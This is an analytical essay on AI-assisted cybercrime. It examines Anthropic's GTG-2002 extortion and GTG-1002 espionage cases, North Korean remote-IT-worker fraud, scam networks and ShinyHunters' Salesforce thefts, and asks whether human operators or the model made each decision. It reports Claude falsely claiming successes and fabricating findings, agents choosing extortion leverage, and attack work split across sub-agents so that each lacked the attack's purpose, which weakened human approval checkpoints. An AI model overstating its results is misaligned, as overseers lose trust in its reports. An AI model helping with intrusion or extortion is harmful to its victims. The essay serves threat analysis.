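The request for anonymous extortion contact specified extortion as the method, so any threat the agent made in response was carrying out an instruction. The request to turn access into money, on its own, would have left the agent to choose between selling the data, extorting its owner and some other scheme, and a threat might then have counted as the model's own choice.

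Other evidence supports this. In the analysis of the financial institution, the ultimate goal is to show complete control of the victim's systems "for extortion purposes". In Moix's account of the church, the operator's request comes before the agent's scheme. The list of requests also includes an instruction to move to the next victim after finishing, and the investigators say in the Hugging Face transcript that the agent did so with "some gentle steering" from the operator.

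Anthropic presents the list as a simulated Claude Code summary, so the requests are in the agent's words, not the operator's, and Anthropic then rewrote them for publication. An idea that the model raised and the operator accepted could therefore look like something the operator requested from the start, and the entries have no timestamps to rule this out. Moix's sequence makes this less likely, but it is a brief retelling of one case in a video for the public.

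Even so, the uncertainty could affect only the start of the campaign. If the model had been the first to mention extortion, while working on an early victim, the operator would still have received the proposal, kept the agent running and directed it against more organisations with the same aim. From then on, extortion would have been the operator's plan, and every later threat would have been part of it. The AI could have chosen extortion throughout only if the operator never knew what the campaign was for.

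The agent chose the leverage, but only after the operator had decided to threaten the victim. Nobody appears to have told it to use donations against the church, or a particular set of defence contracts against the contractor. It found those weak points in the data and built the threats around them. An extortionist needs skill to do this, and a careless one might have missed the donor list altogether.

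As far as Anthropic reports, the agent only proposed approaching the church's donors. The published requests concern breaking into companies and making extortion contact, and none mentions pursuing private individuals named in the files. If the agent had written to donors without asking, it would have brought a new group of people into the attack. Whether that counted as a model-chosen link would depend on how broadly the operator had worded the request for extortion contact, which the published sample doesn't include.

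### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic doesn't name the victims. Threat reports normally don't, since naming an organisation could expose it to further attacks and lawsuits, but without names readers can't match any of the 17 to a known breach or ask one of them what its ransom note looked like.

The company also doesn't say whether anyone paid. It may not know, because Bitcoin payments take place outside Claude. At the 19% payment rate that Coveware recorded for pure data theft in the third quarter of 2025, about three of the 17 organisations would have paid. This estimate assumes, without published support, that all 17 received a demand and that the AI-written notes were about as persuasive as other extortion notes.

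The LockBit leak let outsiders read the criminals' own words, but for GTG-2002 they have no real transcripts, only Anthropic's reconstruction. This limits how well they can judge the quality of the agent's work. They can't check whether the financial figures in a real ransom note were correct or whether its legal threats made sense, because Anthropic's staff wrote the note they have.

Anthropic also says little about failures. The samples include abandoned targets and a request to repair attack tools, which suggest some failures, and Anthropic acknowledges that the early disguises did not work. It doesn't say how many break-ins failed, whether the agent ever misread a victim's accounts or whether it claimed successes it had not achieved. Such errors are likely, since Anthropic wrote in its November report on GTG-1002 that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up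 data. An extortionist who relied on made-up data might demand an absurd sum or threaten to publish files that did not exist.

Anthropic found GTG-2002 partly by luck. In describing a different case, the company mentions that its investigators found the campaign through "ad hoc threat hunting", which means that people went looking for suspicious activity. Anthropic then began building an automated screening tool for this type of attack, added another detection method and shared technical traces with partners. It doesn't say how long the accounts had been active before anyone noticed them, so the month of activity it describes may not be the whole campaign.

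Anthropic's August report does not measure the operator's time. It gives no number of prompts, no session lengths and no estimate of how often the operator stepped in, so "gentle steering" could mean a few words per victim or several hours of supervision. In November the company wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations".

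## Separating the operator's decisions from the model's

Anthropic made that remark in its November 2025 report on GTG-1002, contrasting the extortionist with a group that left much more of the work to Claude. GTG-1002's campaign was espionage. The operators wanted information, and Anthropic reports no ransom note, threat or payment. The case is useful here because Anthropic published details that it did not publish for GTG-2002: an estimate of how people and AI divided the work, a list of the points at which a person had to approve the next step, and timings for two parts of the attack.

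### The targets and the framework

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing it and banning accounts. The operators had picked roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of intrusions. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies what AI models can do, testified under oath to Congress in December that most of the attempts had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The CyberScoop article opens by describing a breach of at least 30 organisations, but 30 was the approximate number of targets. If a handful means about five, the group got into about one target in six.

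The group had written a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, around Claude Code. When an operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. It gave each job to a sub-agent, a separate session of Claude. Each sub-agent received only its own job, without the purpose of the whole attack, then ran ordinary security-testing programs and returned the results. The framework recorded each attack's progress, so it could work on several targets at once and resume an attack days later.

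Anthropic describes in two ways how these jobs were orchestrated. In one passage, Claude breaks the attack into tasks for the sub-agents. In another, Claude is an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose logic moves the attack from one phase to the next. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude planned the work within a phase and ordinary code controlled the order of the phases. In that case, people would have decided the order when they wrote the code, even if nobody was at the keyboard when it ran.

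People built the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest, "human intensive" part of the system. The work included writing scripts, setting up servers and connecting Claude to outside tools. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

Anthropic's later analyses also treat the framework as the unusual part of the case. Guru and colleagues give GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on their risk scale because of how the group chained attack techniques together. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable number of techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that the code and tools attackers build around a model are a more durable sign of a high-risk attacker than the techniques they use. So some of what looks like the model's autonomy in this campaign came from its operators' engineering.

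Later attackers could skip much of that engineering. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that publicly available attack frameworks reproduced much of the same design.

### Where a person had to approve

Anthropic names three decisions that the operators kept for themselves:

- whether to go from scanning a target to breaking in
- whether to use stolen credentials to move further through the network
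- which of the stolen data to take and keep

Anthropic's shorter public account estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. The two versions are compatible because the operators also chose each target and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems, making five decision points in total. Klein told CyberScoop that a person reviewed the list of systems Claude had found before Claude began testing a target's defences.

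These approvals controlled less than their names suggest. In Anthropic's first timed example, Claude found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and confirmed that the code could work before the operator approved the break-in. In the second, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied out password data, created a hidden account to get back in and downloaded the results to a "local system" before the operator approved the "final exfiltration targets". Anthropic doesn't say whose system this was. If it was the group's own, the data had already left the victim, and the operator was deciding only what to keep.

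Even so, the operators seem to have set the pace. Graham testified that they followed the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and stopped for national holidays. Klein said the usage logs recorded activity mostly between 9am and 6pm and none at weekends. Anthropic offers these hours as evidence of who was behind the campaign, but they are also relevant to how autonomous it was. A fully autonomous agent could have worked through the night, but this one ran for a few hours at a time and then needed a review, so it would have stood idle once the staff went home. The operators may also have preferred not to leave it unattended.

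### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

Anthropic's best-known figure for the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. What "the work" means varies from one account to the next:

| Account | What AI did 80–90% of |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's full report | "Tactical" work, with people contributing 10–20% of total effort |
| Anthropic's public post | The campaign |
| Graham's spoken testimony | Work that previously required humans |
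| Graham's written testimony | The campaign's tasks |

The press added another version. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) applies the percentage to the "intrusion lifecycle", from reconnaissance to preparing the data for removal.

The full report's wording is the narrowest. Tactical work doesn't include choosing the targets or the purpose of the attack, so the AI could have done all the tactical work without making either choice. Tactical work probably doesn't include building the framework either.

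Leaving out the time spent building the framework could greatly reduce the measured human share of the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that two engineers spent 320 hours building it, and that each of the 30 targets then took 20 hours of AI work and one hour of human attention. Excluding the building time, people did 30 of 630 hours, or about 5 percent. Including it, they did 350 of 950 hours, or about 37 percent. If the group used the same framework against 300 targets, the human share would fall to about 9 percent. The percentage therefore depends on how often the attackers reuse their software as well as on what the model can do.

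Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the number of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the framework sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second in its public post, then corrected the figure the next day. It also noticed that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which it takes as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material and not writing explanations for people to read.

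The speed of the requests is good evidence that nobody was typing each one. It is weaker evidence about who made the decisions, because a program following a fixed sequence written by a person could send requests just as fast. The evidence also comes from Claude's side of the operation. If an operator tested a password in another window or read stolen files, Anthropic would probably not have seen it, and the human share of the work would look smaller than it was.

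Outside academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about the 90 percent figure. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation "a hybrid model" and doubted the figure because complex phases of an attack are hard to chain together without human validation. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but their largely self-driven orchestration was new.

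Mitrokotsa's objection is stronger against the claim of full autonomy than against the percentage, since Anthropic's own account includes human validation. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Others left out that qualification, including Representative Josh Brecheen, who said at the December hearing that the case showed complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction". Graham wrote in testimony for the same hearing that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points.

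### Why a share of time is not a share of decisions

The two timed examples allow a rough check using the human share of the time, which is human minutes divided by human plus AI minutes. Anthropic gives only ranges, so the lowest possible share is calculated from the shortest human time and the longest AI time, and the highest from the longest human time and the shortest AI time.

| Example | Human time | AI time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
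|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and breaking in | 2–10 minutes | 1–4 hours | 2 ÷ 242 = 0.8% | 10 ÷ 70 = 14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 5–20 minutes | 2–6 hours | 5 ÷ 365 = 1.4% | 20 ÷ 140 = 14.3% |

The human share is therefore about 1 to 14 percent in both examples. The extremes are unlikely, because a long agent run usually leaves more to review. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones, the share was between 3 and 5 percent.

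This is well below the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. Either the rest of the human effort went into work outside the two examples, such as choosing targets and checking results, or Anthropic was measuring something other than time. The examples are consistent with Anthropic's figure but aren't enough to derive it.

Neither percentage measures control. In the first example, the operator spent at most ten minutes reading Claude's findings and approving the break-in. If the operator had refused, Claude would have had no access to the network. Graham compares the arrangement to a ten-person team under one manager. A manager may account for a small part of a team's hours and still decide what the team does.

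Counting decisions doesn't solve the problem, because a count gives trivial and important decisions equal weight. Claude made a great many small choices, such as which service to examine or which password to try where. Four to six human approvals would be a tiny fraction of the total, smaller even than the human share of the time. But the choice of target determines who gets attacked, while a wrong password guess wastes a few seconds.

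The approvals could also give the operators less control than they seem to. An operator with two minutes to read a report knows mostly what Claude put in it. If Claude left out a promising system, the operator had no chance to approve an attack on it, and if Claude recommended one option, the operator may have just agreed. Anthropic doesn't say how often the operators rejected a recommendation, which would help show whether the approvals were real decisions or a formality.

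### Invented results

The operators had a practical reason to keep checking Claude's findings, because some were overstated or made up. According to Anthropic, Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but gives no error rate.

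A program can catch a made-up password because it fails when tried, but recognising an overvalued document takes someone who knows what is already public and what the group's superiors want. An undetected error could also spread, because later sessions resumed from records that Claude kept. If Claude wrongly recorded a system as compromised, that entry might have misled the next session or the next person to take over.

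Anthropic writes that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, which is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting 2 to 10 minutes. Perhaps they did most of the checking where Anthropic couldn't see it, which would make its estimate that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work too high. Or perhaps they checked less carefully than they needed to, and in that case some false results probably got through.

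Some attackers later automated part of the review. One group in Anthropic's September 2026 report used a workflow that retested whether its agents' findings gave working access before adding them to a report. That would catch a false password but not a worthless document. In the same report, Anthropic lists reviewing results among the tasks in which people were still heavily involved.

### Whether the two accounts of the extortion case agree

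In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code made both tactical and strategic decisions in the extortion campaign. In November, it wrote that humans had remained very much in the loop. On a quick reading, the two accounts seem to conflict over whether Claude or the operator was in charge.

The August and November accounts can both be true, because the first concerns who worked out the content of a decision and the second concerns how closely a person was involved. An operator can stay at the keyboard, tell the agent to continue after every step and still accept whatever it proposes. The phrase "was allowed to" in the August announcement by Anthropic (2025) fits this, since it implies that the operator had delegated the decisions and could have taken them back.

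Anthropic also changed its use of the word "strategic". In August, it said Claude made strategic decisions, including which data to take. In November, it listed the final say over stolen data among the strategic decisions that people kept. If both accounts are right, the extortionist let Claude make a choice that the spies kept for themselves, even though the extortionist was more closely involved overall.

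| Decision | GTG-2002 (extortion) | GTG-1002 (espionage) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the attack | Operator | Operators |
| Choice of victims | Operator set the type of equipment to look for; who made the final choice is unknown | Operators entered each target |
| Going from scanning to break-in | No separate approval reported | Operators, after reading Claude's findings |
| Using stolen credentials | Claude, with a file of methods from the operator | Operators approved their use; Claude worked out where they gave access |
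| Which data to take | Claude, with the operator's permission | Claude sorted the data; operators approved the final selection |

According to the sample session summary in the August report, the operator had disabled confirmations, so Claude Code would not have stopped to ask before each action. This fits the contrast between the two operations, in which the extortionist may have steered often but informally, while the spies stepped in rarely and at fixed points. Calling one operation "more autonomous" than the other hides this difference in how the operators intervened.

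Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise different sides of the GTG-2002 case. It was the company's leading example of AI carrying out an attack in August, but by November it was the earlier case against which GTG-1002 looked like an escalation. Anthropic may well be right about the escalation, but it has published no figures for the extortionist's involvement in GTG-2002, so outsiders can't measure the difference.

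### Grading GTG-1002

GTG-1002 gets no grade for linking channels because all its stages took place within computer networks and Anthropic reports no hand-off to another channel. Anthropic does not report that anyone used a stolen file to threaten an employee or that any money moved, although the targets included financial institutions.

Anthropic uses the word "handoff" differently in this case, for transfers between people on the same side. Claude's records allowed one operator to take over from another, and the group apparently passed its continuing access to other teams after the first round of intelligence collection. Anthropic doesn't say what the other teams did. If they later used the stolen information to recruit or pressure someone, that would be a crossing from networks to people, and its grade would depend on who made it.

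Even if each stage had counted as a separate channel, the campaign would not have produced clear links chosen by the model. At the main transitions, Claude asked for permission and a person approved, which the test counts as a request from that person. Between approvals, Claude often decided what to do next, but it was carrying out orders to explore a network or find valuable data. In GTG-2002, Claude did less of its work unsupervised, as far as Anthropic's descriptions show, but it came closer to linking channels because it turned stolen records into threats.

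### Who set the goal

People set the goal in both cases. The extortionist wanted money and asked for an extortion scheme. The spies wanted information from organisations they had chosen, and they gave the sub-agents tasks without saying what the tasks were for, so espionage can't have been the sub-agents' own aim.

The two campaigns therefore show that Claude, under an operator's direction, could find a flaw, work out which records mattered and adjust a plan when something failed. These abilities would matter a great deal if a model ever had harmful aims of its own, but they aren't evidence that it has such aims. Evidence of a separate aim would be, for example, a model attacking an organisation that nobody had asked it to attack, or continuing to steal after its operator told it to stop. Anthropic reports neither. The cases also don't show that a model would never do these things, because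 both operators wanted the attacks to happen and gave Claude few occasions to go against their wishes.

Operators still set the goal when agents run with less supervision. The September 2026 report describes another Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, which ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect material from websites without human involvement. The group had built the agents to gather material that matched state intelligence priorities. Across the cases in that report, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and deciding how to make money from what they stole. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step of the operation.

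## Judging the cases of false identities and fraud

A remote worker with a false identity doesn't have to break into a network, as GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 did, because the employer hires the worker and provides a login. Deceiving people already leads to network access in this scheme, and North Korean workers were using it years before they had chatbots to help.

These workers pose as citizens of other countries, take remote IT jobs and pass most of their pay to the North Korean state. Nam Bada, a human-rights campaigner who has interviewed former workers, says in Hindustan Times' *A Defector Explains the Remote-Work Scam Helping North Korea Pay for Nukes* that the regime seizes up to 90% of a worker's earnings. A group of 11 nations that monitors sanctions puts the 2024 total at up to $800 million.

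### What the workers used Claude for

Anthropic's August 2025 report divides the scheme into four phases:

1. **Persona.** The workers used Claude to invent careers, project histories and technical portfolios. In one of the simulated samples, a user asks which country a Sydney university is in and wants an example of an Australian phone number.
2. **Application and interview.** Claude tailored CVs and cover letters to each job, prepared interview answers and helped during live coding tests.
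3. **Keeping the job.** Claude wrote and explained code, helped with reviewers' comments and drafted messages to colleagues. One simulated user asks what a smiley face means.
4. **Income.** The wages go to the regime. Anthropic doesn't report Claude moving any money, but it thinks each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once.

Anthropic classed 61% of the activity as frontend development (the parts of a website that users see), 26% as scripting and general programming, 10% as interview preparation and 3% as backend development (the software on the server). It also estimates that about 80% of use was consistent with active employment. Programming makes up 90% of the total, so if both estimates cover the same activity, at least a tenth of it was programming outside a job, perhaps for coding tests or portfolios. The categories add up to 100% but don't include inventing identities or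 answering colleagues' emails, both of which Anthropic describes, so they are probably a rough sorting by subject.

So Claude mostly did the work the employer was paying for. A request to fix a settings page looks the same whether it comes from a developer in Ohio or from a North Korean posing as one. Anthropic found the accounts by following up on public reporting and information from partners.

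Anthropic also concludes that the workers depended completely on AI and could not write code, fix bugs or communicate professionally without it. Other evidence suggests that their abilities varied more. Microsoft has reported that some victims counted these workers among their most talented employees. Anton Koh, the defector in the Hindustan Times article, attended an elite school and a top university before the regime sent him to China. Anthropic judges the workers' ability from the questions they ask Claude, and its sample probably leans towards the least skilled because it includes only those who ask for help.

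### OpenAI's account of getting hired

OpenAI's June 2025 report describes several suspected campaigns of the same type, but mostly covers the period before a worker gets the job. OpenAI could not establish the users' locations or nationalities, and said only that their behaviour was consistent with schemes others had publicly connected to North Korea.

The accounts seemed to belong to two types of user, core operators and likely contractors. The core operators, who ran the scheme, used automated scripts to produce CVs in bulk, each matched to a job description and an invented person, whereas users in the campaigns OpenAI had described in February made such personas by hand. The core operators also wrote adverts to recruit contractors and messages to find people in the United States who would take delivery of company laptops. The likely contractors, some apparently in Africa, used ChatGPT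 to complete job applications and to ask the core operators about payment.

ChatGPT helped to write the message that recruited a laptop host, but a person still had to receive the machine and connect it. The FBI (2025) lists other services that such helpers provide, including opening financial accounts, attending interviews in the worker's place and helping to buy access to AI models.

Microsoft (2026) reports that a group it calls Jasper Sleet used a face-swapping app to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents. The workers also used voice-changing software in interviews to hide their accents.

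OpenAI said it could not assess whether the campaigns it found had succeeded. *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports later findings from the security firm Recorded Future that give some idea of the scale of such schemes. One cluster of workers applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, using at least 22 invented personas supported by AI-generated photos and custom ChatGPT assistants. Some personas applied for at least 60 jobs a day. Recorded Future thinks the cluster was highly likely to have worked for at least ten organisations at once.

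### When an employee became an extortionist

Some workers also extort their employers with stolen data. In December 2024, US prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that had allegedly earned at least $88 million in about six years. According to the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*, conspirators stole source code and other sensitive information multiple times and threatened to leak it. One employer refused to pay and suffered hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage after the worker published its data.

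That conspiracy ended in March 2023, according to CyberScoop, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of it took place before workers could have used today's chatbots. The conspirators paid Americans to attend interviews for them and put nonsensical filler text on their fake company websites. These methods were cruder than a face-swapping app, but they got workers into American companies, sometimes for years.

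The security firm Secureworks reported a newer case in October 2024. A contractor copied company data almost immediately after starting work in mid-2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Escalates Fake IT Worker Schemes to Extort Employers*. In what appears to be the same case, SC Media reports that the worker lost the job for poor performance and then sent a six-figure ransom demand. Secureworks called such demands a notable departure from the group's earlier schemes, but if the prosecutors' allegations are true, North Korean workers had been making them since at least early 2023.

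Collier (2025) reports in *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* that extortion attempts by North Korean IT workers had increased since late October 2024 and that the workers had gone after larger organisations. Recently fired workers threatened to publish their former employers' data or give it to a competitor. Collier suggests that American arrests and indictments may have pushed workers to find money in other ways. In the past, a fired worker might recommend another of their own personas for a job at the company. A worker who thinks the employer has discovered the fraud can't do that, and has less to lose by making a threat.

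Sophos' *NICKEL TAPESTRY expands fraudulent worker operations* warns that a worker may steal data within days of being hired and use it for extortion only after the job ends. A company that finds the theft in time may therefore be able to prepare for a demand before it dismisses the worker. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* calls data theft and extortion occasional and says wages remain the primary objective.

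### Whether AI carried the threat

None of these accounts shows AI being used to move from stealing files to demanding a ransom. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) describes workers holding code hostage but mentions AI only in connection with video interviews. Sophos describes the use of generative AI before hiring. Collier and the Justice Department don't mention workers using AI for extortion.

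Later accounts follow the same pattern. IANS's *South Korea, US, nine other countries issue joint alert* (2026) quotes an alert that 11 countries issued in July 2026. The alert warns that the workers use AI to hide their identities and, separately, that they steal data. Human Resources Director reports a New Zealand case in which a worker threatened to release sensitive information after the employer discovered the fraud. The company refused to pay. The same article includes the firm Coder Trove's ten-step outline of the scheme, in which AI produces the applicant's photo and supplies interview answers but has no role in the extortion step.

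Microsoft comes closest to describing a link made by AI. It says Jasper Sleet uses AI to "get hired, stay hired, and misuse access at scale". In a later passage about attackers in general, it says they use AI to analyse stolen data, set ransoms and write extortion messages. But its examples for Jasper Sleet concern identities, job applications, interviews and everyday work, so the two passages together don't show that Jasper Sleet used AI for extortion.

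The lack of reports that these workers used AI to write extortion threats is only weak evidence that they never did. An employer who receives a threat usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and workers who needed Claude's help to write to colleagues may well have wanted help with a ransom email. Even if they did get that help, a human operator would still have linked the job fraud to the extortion unless an AI agent had delivered the threat, which nobody has reported.

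The workers may also have had less use for such an agent. GTG-2002 needed Claude's help to learn about unfamiliar organisations from their files, but an employee who has spent weeks or years inside a company may already know which code would seriously harm it if published.

### Four frauds in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic also describes four shorter cases under the heading "AI-enhanced fraud". The first concerns stealer logs, which contain browser data and other information that malware has copied from victims' computers. A member of a Russian-speaking criminal forum connected Claude to these logs and had it sort the websites each victim visited, rank them by frequency and build a profile of the victim's behaviour. This is data triage applied to private individuals. The profiles could have helped a criminal choose whom to deceive, but Anthropic doesn't report anyone using them this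 way.

In the second case, a Spanish-speaking criminal ran an invitation-only shop that checked and resold stolen credit cards. The owner used Claude Code to build software that tested cards through three validation services. As far as Anthropic's description shows, the software then did the testing without Claude, so a shop could keep running such software after losing access to Claude.

The third case is a Telegram messaging bot marketed to people running romance scams, in which a criminal pretends to fall in love with a victim and then asks for money. The bot offered several AI models and advertised Claude as having "high EQ", meaning emotional intelligence. It had over 10,000 monthly users, but that figure counts customers rather than victims and doesn't show how many completed a scam. One customer could also have written to many people. Anthropic gives an example of a user asking the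 bot for a compliment to send to a potential victim, but no example of a payment.

The fourth service sold synthetic identities, which are invented people often assembled from real and false details. Anthropic says the service's operator used Claude for various parts of it, but Anthropic's list of techniques repeats the text about the card shop, so Claude's role is unclear.

### OpenAI's scam networks

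OpenAI's October 2025 report covers scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It divides a typical scam into three stages. The scammer first messages a stranger (the "ping"), then tries to make them excited or panicked (the "zing"), and finally takes their money or valuable information (the "sting"). Most of the scammers used AI for routine work such as translating, writing messages and producing social media posts.

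One network, probably in Cambodia, had ChatGPT invent biographies for investment experts, then pasted in what appeared to be messages from targets and asked it to continue the conversation in character. Another network invited people, unwittingly including an OpenAI investigator, to WhatsApp groups where about half a dozen fake investors discussed their trades. The scammers wrote every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

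A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some of its staff asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, but it doesn't explain how it counted either use. Three is the highest ratio in that estimate, and the count may miss scammers whom OpenAI hasn't detected. The company also says people use ChatGPT to spot scams millions of times a month. If that means at least two million, a ratio of three implies at least about 670,000 uses a month to commit scams.

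The ratio doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists, because one use can matter far more than another. A scammer can send a single generated message to thousands of phones, while a person who checks a suspicious text may protect only themselves, or may never have intended to reply.

### Grading the links

The table applies the test to the cases so far.

| Possible hand-off | Channels | Who made it | Grade |
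|---|---|---|---|
| Remote job to company login | People to networks | The worker, often through a laptop that a helper had set up | Operator-carried |
| Remote job to wages | People to money | The worker and helpers, who arranged accounts for the employer to pay into | Operator-carried |
| Stolen company files to ransom demand | Networks to people | The worker, usually after losing the job | Operator-carried |
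| Browser data to victim profile | Networks only | No crossing reported | None |
| Stolen cards to resale | Money and accounts only | No crossing reported | None |
| Romance bot's messages to payment | People to money | No payment reported | None |
| Synthetic identity to its use in a fraud | Unclear | No use reported | None |
| Investment scam messages to payment | People to money | Scammers, who used ChatGPT's text to persuade victims to pay | Operator-carried |

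The evidence is strongest for the remote workers' logins, because US prosecutors describe people using remote-access software to reach the laptops from abroad. For the investment scams, the messages pasted into ChatGPT indicate that a person was moving text between the victim and the model. The grade for the ransom demands is less certain because the accounts behind it describe workers making the threats but not how they wrote or sent them.

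### A supply chain and a single operation

Anthropic presents its four fraud cases as part of an "end-to-end fraud supply chain" that runs from analysing stolen data to making money from it. The cases cover much of that route, but Anthropic doesn't report any sale, message or shared account that connects the people involved. They may never have heard of each other. One was active on a Russian-speaking forum, another spoke Spanish, and the romance bot's messages were mainly in Chinese.

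Suppose a romance scammer had bought a victim's profile from the forum member, asked the Telegram bot for messages that suited the victim's interests, persuaded the victim to hand over a card number, and sold the number to the card shop. Claude might have helped with the profile, the messages and the shop's software, but the scammer would have made every link between them. Using the same model at each step wouldn't have connected the steps, because the model wouldn't have passed one customer's results to another.

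A report would need to trace the same victim or the same stolen data through the steps, and show that the AI passed each result to the next step, to establish that one AI had linked them. Anthropic does neither for the August fraud cases.

OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a fraud that really was a single operation, which OpenAI named Date Bait. It very probably ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia with a fake dating service. Adverts written with ChatGPT led to an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, human staff and automated replies continued the conversation until a "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers worked out how much to take from each victim in a final payment, which they called the "kill", and used ChatGPT to put the figures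 into daily reports.

One operation took the same victims through all these steps, with AI helping at nearly every one. The chatbot even moved victims to the next step by sending them to Telegram, as its instructions required. This wasn't a crossing between channels, because it only took victims from one conversation to another. The crossing from people to money came when the mentor persuaded a victim to pay, and the operators made that link. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

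The difference affects what an AI company can achieve by banning an account. Closing the card shop's account would not have affected the romance bot, and a scammer who lost one supplier could have bought from another. If a single operation relies on one model to pass results between steps, a ban could stop the whole fraud, at least until the criminals found another model. The company would also have a record of how the steps were linked. Some operations in 2026 combined fraud with intrusion, which makes such records more useful than separate cases from different criminals.

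## Tracing operations that crossed between networks, people, money and the physical world

One of the largest extortion campaigns of 2025 combined deception with intrusion. In May, ShinyHunters, a loosely organised English-speaking crime group, began phoning employees and talking them into giving it access to their companies' Salesforce systems, which hold customer records. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that by October a website tied to the group carried a threat to publish the stolen data unless Salesforce or the individual companies paid.

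### The Salesforce thefts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes how the thefts worked. A caller posing as IT support persuaded an employee to approve a program the attackers controlled, often an altered copy of Salesforce's own tool for exporting data. The attackers used it to copy customer records, then used stolen logins to reach the company's other cloud services. The extortion came later, sometimes by several months, in calls or emails to employees that demanded bitcoin within 72 hours. In June 2025, an attacker using similar methods took business contact details from one of Google's own Salesforce systems.

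The campaign had two main hand-offs. An employee's approval let the attackers into a network, and the stolen records were later used to threaten people. Google says human callers made the first hand-off and mentions no AI in either, so both are operator-carried. Different criminals may have carried out the second. Google tracks the thieves and the extortionists as separate groups, and suggests that the long delay before the extortion could mean the thieves had found a partner to make money from the data. The thieves automated some of the copying with ordinary scripts.

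Büyükkaya (2025), writing for the security firm EclecticIQ, reports in *ShinyHunters Calling* that the attackers used some victims' Salesforce systems to phone and deceive the victims' own customers. The report doesn't specify whether a person or an AI voice spoke to them. The group's leader, known as ShinyCorp, was also offering stolen airline data for up to $1 million per company.

### Whether AI made the calls

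Büyükkaya says ShinyHunters affiliates used AI voices elsewhere. They abused two commercial calling platforms, Vapi and Bland, whose software can hold a phone conversation in a chosen accent and adapt its story to the other person's responses. EclecticIQ has high confidence that AI-enabled calls were part of the group's expansion.

The published evidence is weaker than that confidence suggests. Büyükkaya illustrates the claim with a workflow diagram and pictures of Bland's interface, but does not connect an AI voice to a particular break-in. The sample recording comes from a simpler automated service that asked Coinbase users to press a key. The same article cites a message in which ShinyCorp says members of Scattered Spider, an allied group, did all the phone deception. Both claims could be true if Scattered Spider's members set up the AI voices, or if some affiliates experimented with them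 while human callers made the important calls.

Later evidence points mostly to human callers. Hackread's *ShinyHunters Target 100+ Firms Using Phone Calls to Bypass SSO Security* cites the security firm Silent Push, which called the method human-led. *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women* (Miller-Osborn, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the alliance around ShinyHunters was advertising for women to call IT help desks, offering $500 to $1,000 per call and a script. The group would have had little reason to pay those rates if it had an equally persuasive AI voice. It could still have used AI for cheap bulk calls and people for the help desks.

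Similar groups also relied on people. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent extortion group that hired its callers. Its first ransom emails usually contained no errors, but some of the follow-ups did. Larsen and colleagues take the errors as a sign that people wrote those follow-ups, but they don't claim that AI wrote the cleaner emails. Help Net Security's *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (2026) describes a campaign much like BlackFile's, in which a person made each call and the attackers controlled the fake login page by hand for each victim.

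Microsoft found that voice phishing through its Teams program rose 502% in a year, according to LBC's *Voice phishing attacks soar as cyber attackers use AI, Microsoft research finds*. The figure counts all such calls, whether or not the callers used AI. The AI use that Microsoft describes alongside the figure is software that masks a caller's accent, so a person still has to speak on the call.

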